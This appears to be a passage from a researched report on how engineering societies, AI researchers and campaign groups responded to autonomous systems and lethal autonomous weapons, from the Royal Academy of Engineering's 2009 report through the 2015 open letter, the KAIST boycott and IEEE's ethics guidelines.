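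McCarthy noted that these products were nearer than driverless cars and had received far less debate. A monitored home might let an older woman stay in her own neighbourhood, or give her family a reason to visit less. She might not understand what the system could do, and might find it hard to refuse if her doctor proposed it. Designers could use "tricks" to make a machine seem to have feelings, and some users might believe they were talking to a person. Most codes of ethics for computing were little help because they assumed knowledgeable users.

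The report recommended asking older people what they wanted and settling whether the person being monitored, the doctor or the company controls the data. It also wanted developers to consider users with cognitive impairments, and warned against leaving ethical issues for programmers to decide. This was probably the more useful of the two case studies, because product designers could act on it immediately, without waiting for a government to redesign the roads.

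### Who is responsible for a death?

In its 2009 report, the Royal Academy of Engineering asked who is responsible if an unmanned vehicle kills someone, and whether the law requires that anyone be. For most machines, the Academy could identify an operator or a designer as responsible. For a fully autonomous system, it is unclear which of the people behind it, such as the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user, should take the blame.

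Responsibility is difficult to assign when a machine learns. Suppose a surgical robot adjusts its technique over a hundred operations and then cuts an artery. The manufacturer sold a machine that did not move that way, the programmer wrote the learning rule but not the movement, and the surgeon did not choose the movement. McCarthy wrote that such a failure "cannot be attributed to any one person". She added that the problem had already delayed adaptive surgical robots, because the surgeon is usually responsible when an operation goes wrong.

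The report offered two ways of thinking about such a system, and McCarthy did not choose between them. People could regard the system as a "robotic person" and blame it for its faults, or as a machine whose accidents are like any other mechanical failure.

There is little reason to blame the robot. It has no money to compensate a victim's family and loses nothing by being found guilty, so blaming it would mainly relieve the people who built and sold it of responsibility. Treating the mistake as a mechanical failure is difficult too, because that normally means a part has stopped working as designed, whereas a learning machine can do harm while working as designed. But the law can make someone pay without finding a culprit. For example, an employer often has to pay for an employee's negligence despite having done nothing wrong. So somebody can still be liable for the surgical robot's mistake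 even if no single person is to blame.

Britain has largely followed this approach for cars. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *The journey to an autonomous transport system* (2020) explains that under a 2018 act the insurer initially covers the damage from a self-driving car's accident, which removed the obstacle the Academy had identified in 2009. The paper also judges that criminal courts would be unlikely to convict an individual engineer, who would lack the necessary guilty state of mind. A 2024 act provides for a company to be responsible for how each authorised self-driving system drives. American practice also treats self-driving cars as machines. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,900 of them over a software fault, much as a manufacturer recalls cars with bad brakes.

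This solution does not work well for weapons. Victims of a road accident mostly need compensation, which an insurer can provide. After an unlawful attack, people also want to know whether somebody committed a crime, and an insurer cannot take on a commander's criminal liability.

McCarthy also argued that people compare autonomous systems with perfection when they should compare them with whatever the systems replace. If a machine fails less often than a human operator, keeping it out of use because it sometimes fails would be counterproductive. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 400 million kilometres. Even if that figure is right, a regulator may reasonably restrict cars that are safer than people on average, because every car in a fleet can share the same software fault.

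The report questioned whether a human should always be able to shut a system down, since an operator who panics or has bad intentions can make things worse by overriding it. This concern is reasonable for a train but much more contentious for a weapon, because many people consider the ability to call off an attack part of human control.

Autonomous machines may make the facts of an accident easier to establish. In 2009 even fatal road accidents received only cursory investigation compared with air or rail accidents. A car that records everything it does could make investigations more thorough, but it would also reduce its passengers' privacy.

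### The choice of civilian cases

The report mentions battlefield robots in its introduction and, near the end, lists defence among the areas it did not examine. The same list includes financial decision systems, nine years before European computing societies made recommendations on automated decisions. The report's only other substantive comment on military use is that public acceptance of autonomous systems "in dangerous military settings" might not transfer to everyday life. This assumes that the public accepts the military systems. Sharkey, at least, did not accept them, and he later told a House of Lords committee that he had been warning publicly about autonomous weapons since 2007.

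The Academy said it chose cars and homes because both would be "quite visible to the general public". In *Autonomous Systems*, a post on her blog, McCarthy (2009) added that their use would probably begin soon and significantly affect people's lives. Neither text explains why the Academy left out defence.

Cars are more visible than weapons, which is a reason to focus on them, but they were not more imminent. Armed forces already had autonomous weapons, while the report described the driverless highway as "still in the distance". There is no evidence that the defence participants steered the discussion away from their own work. A simpler explanation is that the Academy wanted to encourage public debate about products people might buy, and had only 15 pages.

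The report's general attitude would have conflicted with a ban on weapons in any case. McCarthy warned against applying the precautionary principle "too liberally" by imposing a moratorium wherever there was evidence of concern. She cited railways and heart transplants, which people had opposed and then accepted because of their benefits, but that comparison works less well for a machine whose purpose is to kill.

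### The National Engineering Policy Centre

The Academy returned to the ethics of these systems in July 2019 through the National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership it leads. The centre describes itself as the voice of 43 professional organisations representing 450,000 engineers. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, chaired its working group on autonomous systems. Dopping-Hepenstal was a member, as was Chris Elliott, who had given a presentation for the 2009 report.

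A 2020 briefing identified six areas of difficulty: technical assurance, professional responsibility, regulation, oversight, public acceptance and ethics. The Royal Academy of Engineering said the centre had consulted members of the public as well as engineers, policymakers and regulators, a consultation that the 2009 report had recommended but not included.

The transport paper that December covered safety in much more detail than the 2009 report. Engineers have traditionally used mathematical proofs to show that software behaves as designed. The National Engineering Policy Centre explained that this becomes impractical when a program runs to millions of lines and changes constantly, and that no such method yet worked for driving software that relies on machine learning from end to end. Testing each component separately is not enough, because failures can arise from how components interact.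 The Centre therefore called for new verification methods, alongside simulation and road trials.

The National Engineering Policy Centre then looked for ways to turn such principles into requirements. At a workshop in April 2022, regulators of nuclear power, shipping and workplace safety discussed IEEE's work on standards for transparency, safe failure and verification. The centre's *Autonomous systems* (2023) recommended training for regulators and encouraged public buyers to promote such standards. It also noted a limit on the standards' influence, since Britain's nuclear regulator asks companies for evidence that a system is safe but does not tell them which standard to follow.

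None of this work covered weapons. The National Engineering Policy Centre's web page on the project, *Autonomous systems*, lists studies of transport and healthcare but none of defence. The transport paper mentions the Ministry of Defence only because the ministry reportedly tested a drone in Australia after struggling to get permission in the UK.

The Academy held an online debate with the arms manufacturer BAE Systems to coincide with the transport paper. In *Opportunities in autonomy* (2020), a BAE Systems page promoting the event, the company's technology director wrote that there should always be a "human in the loop" for key decisions, including the use of lethal force. The Academy did not adopt a position of its own.

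Muffy Calder, a computer scientist who belonged to the centre's working group and chaired that debate, spoke to a parliamentary committee about weapons in May 2023. The House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) records her explanation that a human "in the loop" can start or stop particular actions, whereas a human "on the loop" oversees the whole system but not each event. She also urged the committee to ask which part of a weapon uses AI, since software that runs the air conditioning matters less than software that fires the weapon. Calder appeared as a professor at the University of Glasgow, not on behalf of the Academy.

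## Researchers who called for a ban: ICRAC, FIfF and the 2015 open letter

In 2009, Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann. Sharkey had contributed to the Academy's report that year, but he did not wait for an engineering body to take a position on weapons. Other researchers who wanted a clear position also worked outside the large societies, either by joining associations that already had a political aim or by collecting signatures from colleagues.

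### Two small associations

ICRAC's members work in computer science, AI and robotics, but also in law, political science and philosophy. They write mainly for diplomats. ICRAC says that for the first session of the UN expert group, in November 2017, it sent delegates a memorandum of frequently asked questions that began with what artificial intelligence is. For the August 2019 session, ICRAC members Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini wrote a working paper on what makes human control "meaningful". ICRAC also speaks at the talks and has sent submissions to the UN Secretary-General.

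ICRAC helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that has pressed for a treaty since 2013. A diplomat who asks an ICRAC member how image recognition fails is therefore asking someone who already wants autonomous weapons banned. The explanation may still be correct, but the diplomat would be sensible to check it with someone else.

The German association, FIfF, is older and broader. Its name means "forum of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility". It has about 700 members in teaching, research, software development and other computing work, according to *Wissenschaft für den Frieden* (2023), an issue of its quarterly journal, FIfF-Kommunikation. Its interests range from data protection to sustainability, and it has regional groups and a yearly conference.

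FIfF's members elect its board, but few come to the meetings to vote. At the November 2023 meeting, 26 members entitled to vote were present, under 4% of the total. Public statements were on the agenda, but the members adopted none. Signed articles in the journal express only their authors' views, although the editors are committed to the association's aims.

### ICRAC's technical case

In May 2025 governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, outside the CCW. ICRAC made statements there on ethics, security and technology. The technical statement is Asaro (2025), *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*.

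Asaro began with unpredictability. Before an army fields a weapon, it needs evidence about how the weapon will behave in places its designers have never seen. He told delegates that the methods for verifying and validating AI systems "do not yet exist, if they are possible at all". The software makes predictions from past data, but war keeps producing situations that the data do not contain, and up-to-date data are hard to collect where people are fighting. If the enemy starts moving its guns in civilian lorries, for example, the army has to retrain the software. A substantial update can damage functions that worked before, so the testers should start again, but an army under attack is unlikely to wait for them.

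Asaro expected armed forces to also use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Such systems produce false output that is hard to tell from accurate output. He argued that engineers can manage these errors but cannot eliminate them because of how the systems are designed.

He argues that the speed of autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict. If a faulty sensor reports an attack, a weapon could respond, and the other side's weapons could respond to that before anyone has checked the first reading. Leaders who do not understand the limits of their weapons may also become overconfident and strike first.

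Asaro's example of the problem of scale was software that lists targets faster than people can check whether each one is lawful. Even if a missile always hits the chosen building, its accuracy does not show that the choice was right.

Asaro's claim about verification is too strong as a general statement, because engineers can prove limited properties of some AI systems, but it is close to true for the systems that matter here. The National Engineering Policy Centre had found the same gap in driving software based on machine learning, and roads are more orderly than battlefields. The evidence on scale is less direct, because software that proposes targets to a human is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. Its record mainly shows that human approval can be a weak safeguard. Asaro also gave no error rates for machines or soldiers, so his prediction that autonomous weapons will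 probably harm more civilians rests on judgment.

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, who criticised the campaign for a ban, gave a fuller account of target recognition in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018). They explained that existing weapons compare sensor readings with a library of stored signatures. This works for large and distinctive objects such as tanks, radars and missile batteries, but the software cannot assess what surrounds them, including any civilians. Fighters who wear no uniform are harder still to recognise. If people looking at photographs cannot tell child soldiers from children playing at war, they cannot label the photographs a machine would need to learn the difference.

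ICRAC and these critics agree on much of the engineering but draw opposite conclusions. ICRAC wants states to prohibit the weapons, whereas Ganascia and colleagues expected technical problems to delay them, "perhaps indefinitely". That expectation depends on armies refusing to buy weapons that recognise people badly. Many armies bought landmines, which cannot recognise people, so the expectation seems optimistic.

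### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

The main reply to ICRAC is that human soldiers make terrible mistakes too. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin holds that a robot could behave more ethically than a soldier because it would stay calm and follow the laws of war. He argued the point against Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch in an ACM magazine. In a 2015 article that Gizmodo quoted at length, the technology journalist Evan Ackerman asked whether armed robots might cause fewer casualties on both sides than armed humans. He thought nobody could stop such robots from appearing, so engineers should make them ethical. In Geneva, American and British delegates have argued that automatic target identification can make attacks more precise and so reduce the risk to civilians.

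It is right to compare machines with humans, as McCarthy had argued about cars in the Academy's report, but calmness solves only part of the problem. A soldier may shoot a farmer out of fear or because he mistakes a spade for a rifle, and a machine can make the same mistake. Ganascia and colleagues considered Arkin's argument suspect because the law requires an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians and to judge whether the force is proportionate, which takes more than calmness.

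Stuart Russell of Berkeley has a different objection. In his 2022 essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he accepted that machines might become better than people at recognising lawful targets. But he wrote that the argument for autonomy assumes armies would use the new weapons as they now use piloted drones. If autonomy makes attacks cheap, there may be many more of them, by more parties and against other kinds of target. For example, a weapon that halves civilian deaths per attack will still increase the total by half if it leads to three times as many attacks.

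Russell's objection shows that testing accuracy on a firing range cannot settle whether autonomous weapons would kill more civilians. It does not prove that they would, because nobody knows the real numbers. Russell came to regard the dispute over accuracy as a distraction on both sides, and he called the campaign's early emphasis on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake".

### The open letter of July 2015

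Russell became involved in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support in a campaign against killer robots. The email raised the possibility of a robot shooting a child who was holding a toy gun. He suggested starting with a professional code of conduct for computer scientists, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans". That would have been a job for the professional societies, but he ended up addressing governments instead.

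In April 2015 Stuart Russell spoke to the CCW meeting in Geneva as an expert on AI. He compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program, whose programmers write the rules but do not choose the moves. He also tried to appeal to national self-interest. He argued that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container might hold a million of them. Since none would need a pilot, a small group could release them all at once. Russell recalled that the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk and that the Americans and British did not.

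AI researchers who supported a treaty decided they needed more than presentations. On 28 July 2015 they released an open letter in Buenos Aires, at the opening of IJCAI, the field's main international conference. The press release, Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), names Russell as one of the letter's drafters. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote in The Conversation that he had helped instigate it. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, hosted the letter and checked the signatures.

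The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It excludes cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, but covers, for example, an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet set criteria. The word "offensive" seems to leave room for the Phalanx gun and similar defences, but the letter does not define it. Two critics replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Ban or No Ban, Hard Questions Remain on Autonomous Weapons* that offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart, citing the Phalanx. They had a point, since a gun that protects a ship also protects it while it attacks someone else. "Meaningful human control" is no clearer, as the UN talks have shown.

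The signatories' main argument was that if one major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would follow and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons need no rare materials, they argued, so armies could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would get them on the black market. They said most AI researchers do not want to build AI weapons, just as most chemists and biologists do not want to build chemical or biological weapons, and they feared that military AI would turn the public against all AI.

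Unlike ICRAC's arguments from unreliability, which weaken as the software improves, this case gets stronger. Better software gives people more reason to fear cheap weapons in many hands, because a quadcopter that reliably finds its victim is more useful to an assassin.

Ganascia and colleagues examined the letter and found much of it unclear. They doubted that autonomous weapons were better suited to assassination or ethnic killing than existing weapons were. They also rejected the comparison with gunpowder and nuclear arms, because each of those brought a large increase in firepower, whereas autonomy changes who or what picks the target. This last objection is partly right, but it overlooks how many weapons could be used. A million drones that need no pilots would be something new, even though a single drone has no more firepower than a grenade.

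If cheap mass killing is the main danger, a narrower ban might deal with it. In late 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They considered setting a minimum weight and explosive charge for such weapons, which would rule out small ones aimed at people and let the major powers keep their autonomous tanks and submarines. They modelled the idea on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Russell thought such a rule would be better than nothing, but he feared that manufacturers would keep pressing against the limit and that the rule would concede the principle that machines may choose whom to kill.

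### Who signed the letter

The number of signatures depends on the date. The press release counted over a thousand AI and robotics researchers and nearly a thousand other people. A day later, Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported over 1,700 researchers and more than 11,000 others. A later copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 2,981 and 17,190, and Russell's essay gives 4,667 and nearly 27,000. Researchers' share of the signatories fell from about half to about one in seven, so most of the roughly 30,000 people who signed had no special knowledge of AI.

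The list of researchers is still impressive, and includes Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and six past presidents of AAAI. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired AAAI's first panel, both signed. Russell wrote that "almost the entire leadership of the field" had done so. That may be true of the leadership, but a letter does not record who declined to sign, so it cannot show what most researchers thought, which surveys are better suited to measure.

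There is no sign that IJCAI or any professional society endorsed the letter. The conference provided the occasion for its release and the press room. IJCAI's president, Francesca Rossi, signed as an individual, and Tegmark counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories. The press release prints memberships next to many names, such as "member of AAAI, ACM, IEEE" for one professor, which readers could mistake for endorsements by those societies.

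Walsh helped to organise a second letter in 2017, for founders and heads of AI and robotics companies. The Future of Life Institute listed the leading deep learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Jürgen Schmidhuber among the signatories. They urged the UN to proceed with its work on autonomous weapons, which had stalled because of funding problems. Company heads can make commitments for their companies, unlike professors, who cannot do so for their universities, but this letter was also a request to governments.

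### Eighteen months or thirty years?

The 2015 signatories wrote that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Many of their allies expected them to take longer; Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel peace laureates had said they could be developed within 20 to 30 years. Russell wrote that he could not fathom where that figure came from. He asked colleagues in robotics, who told him "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some autonomy was probably already achievable in certain situations.

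The roboticists assumed that autonomous weapons could be built from existing parts. By 2015 small drones could fly through narrow gaps, and software for driverless cars could follow pedestrians and vehicles on video. Computer games had programs that made tactical decisions, and armies already had guns and explosives light enough for a drone to carry. Russell argued that the weapons also did not need to be as reliable as driverless cars, which have to avoid nearly every mistake. He considered a weapon that works 80% of the time good enough for an army, because it can send three. If the failures are independent, at least one will work in more than 99% of cases. But this calculation leaves out the risk of hitting people by mistake, which increases when an army sends three weapons.

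The campaigners were probably thinking of a different machine, one that could take over a soldier's job. Human Rights Watch worried that a machine could mistake a toy gun for a real one and would lack human compassion. These are problems for a robot that patrols a street and decides whom to shoot. According to Ganascia and colleagues, a machine that lawfully replaced a soldier would have to describe its surroundings mathematically, recognise what matters in them, and check whether its planned action is humane, discriminating and proportionate. It is reasonable to guess that this will take twenty or thirty years, or that it will never happen.

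On this reading, the roboticists were estimating when someone could build a machine that finds and kills people, and the campaigners when one could do a soldier's work.

The first question now has a fairly clear answer, though the best-known case is weaker evidence than people often suppose. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer revealed the Kargu, a multicopter that carries explosives. The current version is the size of a dinner plate and flies at up to 90 miles an hour. Russell cited a 2021 UN report that Kargus in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. He described the attack as autonomous, but "remotely" could mean that someone was steering. A group of German researchers who also wanted a ban acknowledged that the UN could not confirm a fully autonomous attack.

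There is less doubt about what other weapons can do. The Harpy had been seeking out radars for years before the letter, so for targets of that kind even 18 months was too long. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises a related weapon, the Harop, as one that "searches, finds, identifies, attacks and destroys targets". Donaldson, Carver and Allde (2018), in *Killer robots*, a briefing for the United Nations Association in Britain, also described a sentry gun that Samsung and Korea University had designed for South Korea's border by 2006, with tracking and firing in one unit. On the day of the letter's release, Russell told GBH (2015) about a weapon that normally needs a person's approval before it kills, but "if you flip the switch, it's in automatic mode". He may have been thinking of this sentry gun.

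In their 2025 chapter for AAAI, Conitzer and Russell pointed to drones in Ukraine, but many of those drones are autonomous only at the end of their flight. A pilot chooses the target, and software keeps the drone on course after jamming cuts the radio link. Under the strict definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. It is a short step, largely in software, from a drone that selects its own target.

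So the roboticists were much closer to the truth about what engineers could build. The campaigners' window of 20 to 30 years from 2013 runs from 2033 to 2043, so it has not begun. Nobody has shown a machine that can make a soldier's legal judgments in a town full of civilians, and ICRAC's 2025 statement suggests that testers would not know how to certify one.

The longer estimate was convenient for governments that opposed a treaty. When Russell addressed the CCW in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why delegates were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell had brought a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny quadcopters murder politicians and students. It opens with an arms manufacturer's sales talk, which many of Russell's AI colleagues thought was real.

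### The boycott of KAIST

In 2018 researchers used their cooperation as leverage. That February the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's leading universities, opened a research centre for defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. According to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*, Hanwha was one of two South Korean makers of cluster munitions. The Engineer reported that people at the opening discussed weapons that would search for and eliminate targets without human control.

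Walsh asked the university for assurances and did not get them. In early April, he and 55 other AI and robotics researchers from 30 countries announced a boycott in an open letter. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work on its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control" (Fortune, 2018). Hinton signed this letter too. UN talks on autonomous weapons were about to begin in Geneva, which helped the story spread.

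KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied within hours that the university had no intention of developing killer robots. Crowder (2018) reported that Walsh at first thought the answer left some questions open. Shin also promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018). In their statement, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build 'killer robots'*, they praised a "swift and clear commitment".

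In less than a week, 56 prominent researchers thus obtained a public promise of the kind that diplomats had failed to agree on in four years. They could do so because a university, unlike an arms ministry, needs visitors, joint projects and a good reputation abroad, and the researchers could withhold some of these.

The boycott's effect on the laboratory's work is less certain. The centre stayed open, and Hanwha remained its partner. Shin maintained that KAIST had never planned such weapons, so the boycott may have stopped a project or only led KAIST to deny having one. His promise repeated the researchers' phrase "meaningful human control" but left KAIST to decide what counts as meaningful, and it did not provide for outside inspection. Walsh had not asked KAIST to give up all military research, and he said AI had plenty of good military uses.

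### The pledge of 2018

Three months later the Future of Life Institute announced a pledge at the IJCAI conference in Stockholm. The 2015 letter had told governments what to do, but in this pledge researchers and companies promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support such work by others. They also agreed that nobody should ever delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, as WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* reported. According to Fortune (2018), they still wanted laws, but said they would hold themselves to this standard until governments passed them.

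At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted 2,400 individuals and over 160 companies and organisations as signatories. Two were scientific societies, the European Association for AI and the Swedish AI Society. Unlike the presidents' signatures in 2015, these committed the societies themselves, at least formally. How far they reflect members' views depends on who in each society decided to sign.

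Donaldson and colleagues put the number of signatories in September at over 200 organisations and 2,600 individuals. Their own employer was one of the organisations and, as a campaigning charity that makes no weapons, gave up little by signing. Many of the individuals also gave up little, if the 2015 letter was right that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons. The pledge restricts researchers in object tracking or drone navigation more, because an arms company could use their results. They have to decide for themselves what "support" means, since the pledge sets up no body to interpret it and no penalty for breaking it.

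Companies can also withdraw their promises. In 2018, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, and a month later its sister company Google DeepMind signed the pledge. Google removed its promise from its principles in February 2025.

### The German researchers' appeal of 2021

In Germany, a group of AI researchers and computer scientists went further than the 2015 signatories. On 1 November 2021 they published an appeal to the leaders of the three parties negotiating a coalition government. The text appears in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* ("Stop the arming of drones for the Bundeswehr", 2021). Scientists at the University of Oxford led the effort, and several FIfF members were among the first to sign. They signed as individuals, and FIfF's membership had not made a decision to issue the appeal.

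Some of the reasons resemble ICRAC's. The researchers wrote that a machine "sees" a person only as a long list of numbers and does not understand the value of a life. They warned that algorithms can be unreliable and opaque when applied to real data, and that a false alarm could set off an escalation nobody could stop.

Their most original argument was about verification. They wrote that every modern remotely piloted armed drone is only a software update away from being a fully autonomous weapon, and that nobody can prove the update has taken place. An inspector can see whether a drone carries a missile, but not whether a pilot or a program fires it. The researchers concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons had to include remotely piloted armed drones, which the 2015 letter had expressly left out.

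They were right about the inspector, and the same difficulty affects any treaty that separates permitted drones from forbidden ones by their software. But the remedy would require armies to give up weapons they already have and value, including ones that a person controls throughout. The coalition parties did not accept it. Later that November they agreed to allow armed drones for the German military, while rejecting lethal weapons entirely outside human control. Three months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and both armies came to depend on armed drones.

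## The IEEE's ethics guidelines and their chapter on autonomous weapons, 2016–2019

Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, also worked on the issue of autonomous weapons within the IEEE, the largest professional society for engineers, with over 400,000 members in more than 160 countries. In April 2016 its standards association, which publishes technical specifications such as the one for Wi-Fi, started a programme on the ethics of AI. Volunteers in the programme wrote guidelines called *Ethically Aligned Design*. The 2016 and 2017 drafts include a chapter that condemns weapons that attack people without human control. Neither AAAI nor the Royal Academy of Engineering had gone that far. The final 2019 edition omits the chapter.

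### How volunteers wrote the guidelines

The programme is usually known as the IEEE Global Initiative. IEEE (2018) described it as an "Industry Connections program" supervised by the standards association's board. Such programmes let people work on a subject together before anyone has drafted a formal standard, and their publications do not go through the ballot that a standard needs.

The roboticist Alan Winfield co-chaired the committee on general principles. Winfield (2016) recalled that its members worked mostly by telephone and met in person in The Hague at the end of August, and that the timetable was "very demanding". The first draft came out on 13 December, eight months after the programme began. More than 100 people had contributed to it.

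IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) has eight chapters, each by a different committee, on subjects ranging from personal data to law. The committees divided each subject into "issues" and gave some background and one or more "candidate recommendations" for each. Before settling anything, they asked the public to comment on the recommendations by 6 March 2017, and they received over 200 pages.

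By the second draft, in December 2017, the number of contributors had grown to more than 250, according to IEEE, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. The text had grown from eight sections to 13 and from about 80 issues to more than 120. Readers sent over 300 pages of comments on it. IEEE called the 2019 version the "first edition" because it regarded the earlier two as drafts for discussion.

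IEEE's process was far more open than AAAI's invitation-only panel. Anyone could comment on the drafts, and the comments are still public. But people who volunteer for an ethics committee are probably more worried about ethics than the average electrical engineer, and IEEE's members never voted on the text.

The selection effect was strong in the weapons committee, which IEEE listed in 2019 as chaired by Asaro. The committee's reading lists in the first draft cited an ICRAC leaflet three times and papers by Noel Sharkey, another ICRAC founder, three times. They also included the Pentagon's Defense Science Board and a British military doctrine note, but nothing by Ronald Arkin, who argues that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers. The committee's chapter, "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems", is best read as an argument by informed people who had already taken a side.

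### What counts as being "in the loop"

The committee complained that states often cited the lack of clear definitions as a reason not to control autonomous weapons. It proposed using "autonomy" only to mean handing decisions to a machine, and considering each function of a weapon separately. For example, a weapon might search for targets by itself but leave a person to choose which to attack. Like Russell in Geneva, the committee compared the relevant kind of autonomy to that of a chess program.

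It then described problems with the idea of a human "in the loop". Suppose a weapon asks for permission to fire on a lorry and the operator agrees. If the answer takes less than a second, little can have changed. If it takes several minutes, a bus may have stopped beside the lorry. The operator could look again, but that adds to her mental load at a critical moment. Or the software could judge whether the scene has changed too much and, if so, withdraw its request, but then the machine is making part of the operator's decision. It is also often unclear whether her permission covers one shot or an attack that continues until the lorry is destroyed.

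The answers to these questions can be measured in seconds and rounds of ammunition, so an engineer could write them into a specification, which is hard to do with the word "meaningful". The committee did not answer the questions, but recommended that armed forces, humanitarian organisations and others work out good practice at a joint workshop.

### Human control over each attack

The committee took a stricter position on autonomous weapons than most governments. It wrote that "there must be meaningful human control over individual attacks" and called for a prohibition on autonomous weapons without such control. It considered designing an autonomous weapon for use against people unethical. A weapon meant for that purpose had to be semi-autonomous, with a human operator controlling the critical functions, perhaps through a hardware interlock, a physical device that prevents the weapon from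 firing until the operator releases it.

The committee allowed only defensive autonomous weapons that attack objects, not people, and even then it wanted a human commander to be "present and situationally aware". A Phalanx gun that shoots down a missile while the ship's officers watch would pass this test, but the same gun firing automatically at a small boat would fail because there are people in the boat. The Harpy would probably fail too, because although its targets are radars, armies use it offensively. The committee did not explain whether "present" includes a drone pilot on another continent, who may see a target better than an officer on the next hill.

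The committee's reasons were partly strategic. A weapon that responds to threats by itself could start a war that no leader chose. If the balance of power between two countries depends on the software in their weapons, an update or a hack could upset it overnight. It also feared "flash crash" scenarios, a reference to the day in 2010 when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Like Russell, the committee warned that large numbers of pilotless weapons could amount to a weapon of mass destruction.

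Another reason was that autonomous weapons replace people who might refuse an order to massacre civilians. A government normally needs many people to pass on and carry out such an order, but if one officer can launch a thousand weapons, nobody else has to agree. Better software does not weaken this argument, because it does not depend on the machines making mistakes. It does depend on how often soldiers refuse. The history of massacres gives reason to doubt that they often do, but the possibility of refusal is still worth keeping if there would be no other obstacle.

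The committee weakened its case by treating three different standards as interchangeable. It condemned weapons outside the limits of "appropriate human judgment", "effective human control" or "meaningful human control". The first phrase resembles the language of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons. An American officer could therefore accept this condemnation and still reject the committee's demand for control over individual attacks.

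### Records, explanations and predictable behaviour

Much of the rest of the chapter is advice on how to build such weapons safely. The committee wanted to prohibit most of them, but it allowed for some defensive systems, and many of its measures also suit semi-autonomous weapons.

The committee's main concern in the chapter on autonomous weapons was accountability. A commander needs to know when it is reasonable to use a weapon, and an operator needs to know what state it is in and what is happening around it. The operator of a gun such as the Phalanx can do little more than decide when to switch it off. The committee recommended logs that identify the user, and an audit trail recording what people authorised and when. It also wanted displays that let an operator question the system's "goals, reasons and constraints", so that a court could fairly hold the operator responsible.

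An operator needs explanations before anyone can hold her accountable. If the software draws a green box around an ambulance and she approves the target because of the box, a log will prove that she pressed the button but not that she could have known better. The committee wrote in its introduction that it wanted people to be able to interpret and explain automated decisions, both at the time and afterwards.

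The claim, also in the introduction, that audit trails "ensure" meaningful human control goes too far. If nobody controlled an attack, even a perfect audit trail would only show that. The prospect of an investigation may make commanders more careful, but the record comes too late to help the people the weapon hit.

The committee took its idea for preventing tampering from a 2013 paper by ICRAC's Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann. If the part that waits for human approval is a separate box, a technician can disconnect it and make the weapon fully autonomous. The committee recommended building it into the hardware that operates the weapon, to make it hard to remove. It also wanted tamper-proof storage for the authorisation signals, based on designs that others could inspect. Five years later German researchers objected that no inspector can tell whether a software update has made a drone autonomous.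 The IEEE draft offered a partial solution, though an inspector would still need a government's permission to open the weapon.

A weapon's behaviour is hard to predict because engineers can simulate it only in the situations they think of, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed. A weapon that learns can also behave differently later than it did in tests. The committee therefore asked engineers to aim to make the combination of user, machine and surroundings predictable, and wanted to require a well-informed human in the loop.

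It makes sense to look at the whole combination, since a Harpy is more predictable over open sea than over a city. But putting a person in the loop does not make the machine more predictable. It lets someone stop the machine after it proposes something unexpected, and how useful that is depends on how much time and information she has.

The committee also noted that no standards existed for verifying that an autonomous weapon meets ethical and legal requirements. It wrote that this "should be feasible" and recommended a comprehensive set of test protocols. Asaro was more pessimistic in 2025, when he told UN delegates that methods for verifying AI systems might not be possible. His view is closer to the truth where the law requires judgment. Tests can measure how often a weapon mistakes buses for tanks, but not whether the military advantage of destroying a particular tank justifies the likely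 deaths of civilians nearby.

### Spies, warlords and runaway conflicts

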